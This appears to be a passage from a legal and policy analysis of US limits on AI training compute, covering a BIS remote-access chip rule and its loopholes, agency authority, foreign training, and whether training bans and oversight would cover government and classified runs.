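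The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. At the working speed used earlier, 750 chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore limits how much computing a customer can use at once, rather than the total used in a run. It adds up computing across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share work as a unified whole. A Chinese developer might still rent just under the limit from each of a dozen unconnected companies and train across their sites with little communication between them. The government could argue that the run itself linked the sites,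 but their owners might not know about one another.

The rule makes chip sellers responsible for much of the detection. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and a refusal to provide this information is a warning sign they must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if their use changes. A data centre that was already serving customers covered by the rule must get a licence by February 17, 2027 or face future export restrictions.

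A court might strike down part of the restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority for all of the restriction, given the bureau's earlier opinions on cloud computing. BIS had also supported the House's bill on remote access, which has not become law. It now maintains that some remote rentals of these chips have been illegal since 2023. The government's best argument is that it controls the chips, which are plainly goods, and may attach conditions to their use. This argument is stronger than the one behind the June order against Anthropic, where the customers received only a model's answers.

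The November rule does not restrict most foreign training. An American or European company may train a model with 10^27 operations in a Norwegian data centre without a licence for that use. The Biden administration's unenforced control on exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations came closest to a size limit abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) notes that the control extended to some models made abroad in facilities with controlled American equipment. But the control did not forbid training, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule formally removed it.

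To limit foreign runs, a government could apply Belfield's idea of conditional chip sales to individual data centres, and supply only those that agreed not to exceed 10^26 operations per training run. Most countries would have little choice but to accept at first, but the condition would give them another reason to buy from China as its chips improved, particularly if American companies could still train larger models at home.

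### The government's own training runs

A ban that says "no person" may train a large model might not apply to the government that enacted it. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court repeated its presumption that "person" does not include the federal government, and held that the Postal Service could not use a procedure for challenging patents. But in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court had held that a law saying "no person" could intercept messages applied to federal agents. A court would consider the training ban's purpose and could reasonably rule either way.

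The early summary of Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill refers to any "person or entity", which makes it somewhat easier to argue that the bill covers government agencies but doesn't settle the question. S. 4214 forbids data centre construction without specifying by whom and has no exception for the armed forces, so it would seem to stop a new Pentagon data centre too. In either law, Congress should state whether government agencies are covered.

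One argument for exempting the military is that it may need to study dangerous models to defend against them. But a model that escapes control is just as dangerous if a government trained it. An exemption would also tempt developers to do their largest runs under military contracts. If Congress wanted an exemption, it could at least require that the weights stay in government custody and that a named official approve each run.

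Congress has restricted the government's own weapons research before. In 1993 it barred the nuclear laboratories from research that could lead to a new low-yield nuclear weapon, and it repealed the ban in 2003. Congress could similarly forbid agencies to spend money on any training run above 10^26 operations. A president might object that this interferes with the role of commander in chief, but the Constitution gives Congress control of military funding.

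Checking a classified run is harder, because the public, most judges and most engineers would not know about it. A private group would struggle to sue over a run it could not prove existed, and the government could refuse to produce secret evidence. People with access to classified information, such as inspectors general and members of the congressional intelligence committees, would have to do the checking. Employees could report a violation to them but not to the press.

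The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, is a useful precedent. Its cleared staff inspect the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, but the board can only make recommendations, which the department may reject. A board for classified training runs would need the power to stop them. Its inspectors could count the chips, read the power meters and compare both with the agency's declared work, and so learn a lot without seeing what a model was for. China would have no reason to trust an American board's findings, and would presumably refuse to admit American inspectors to its own military sites.
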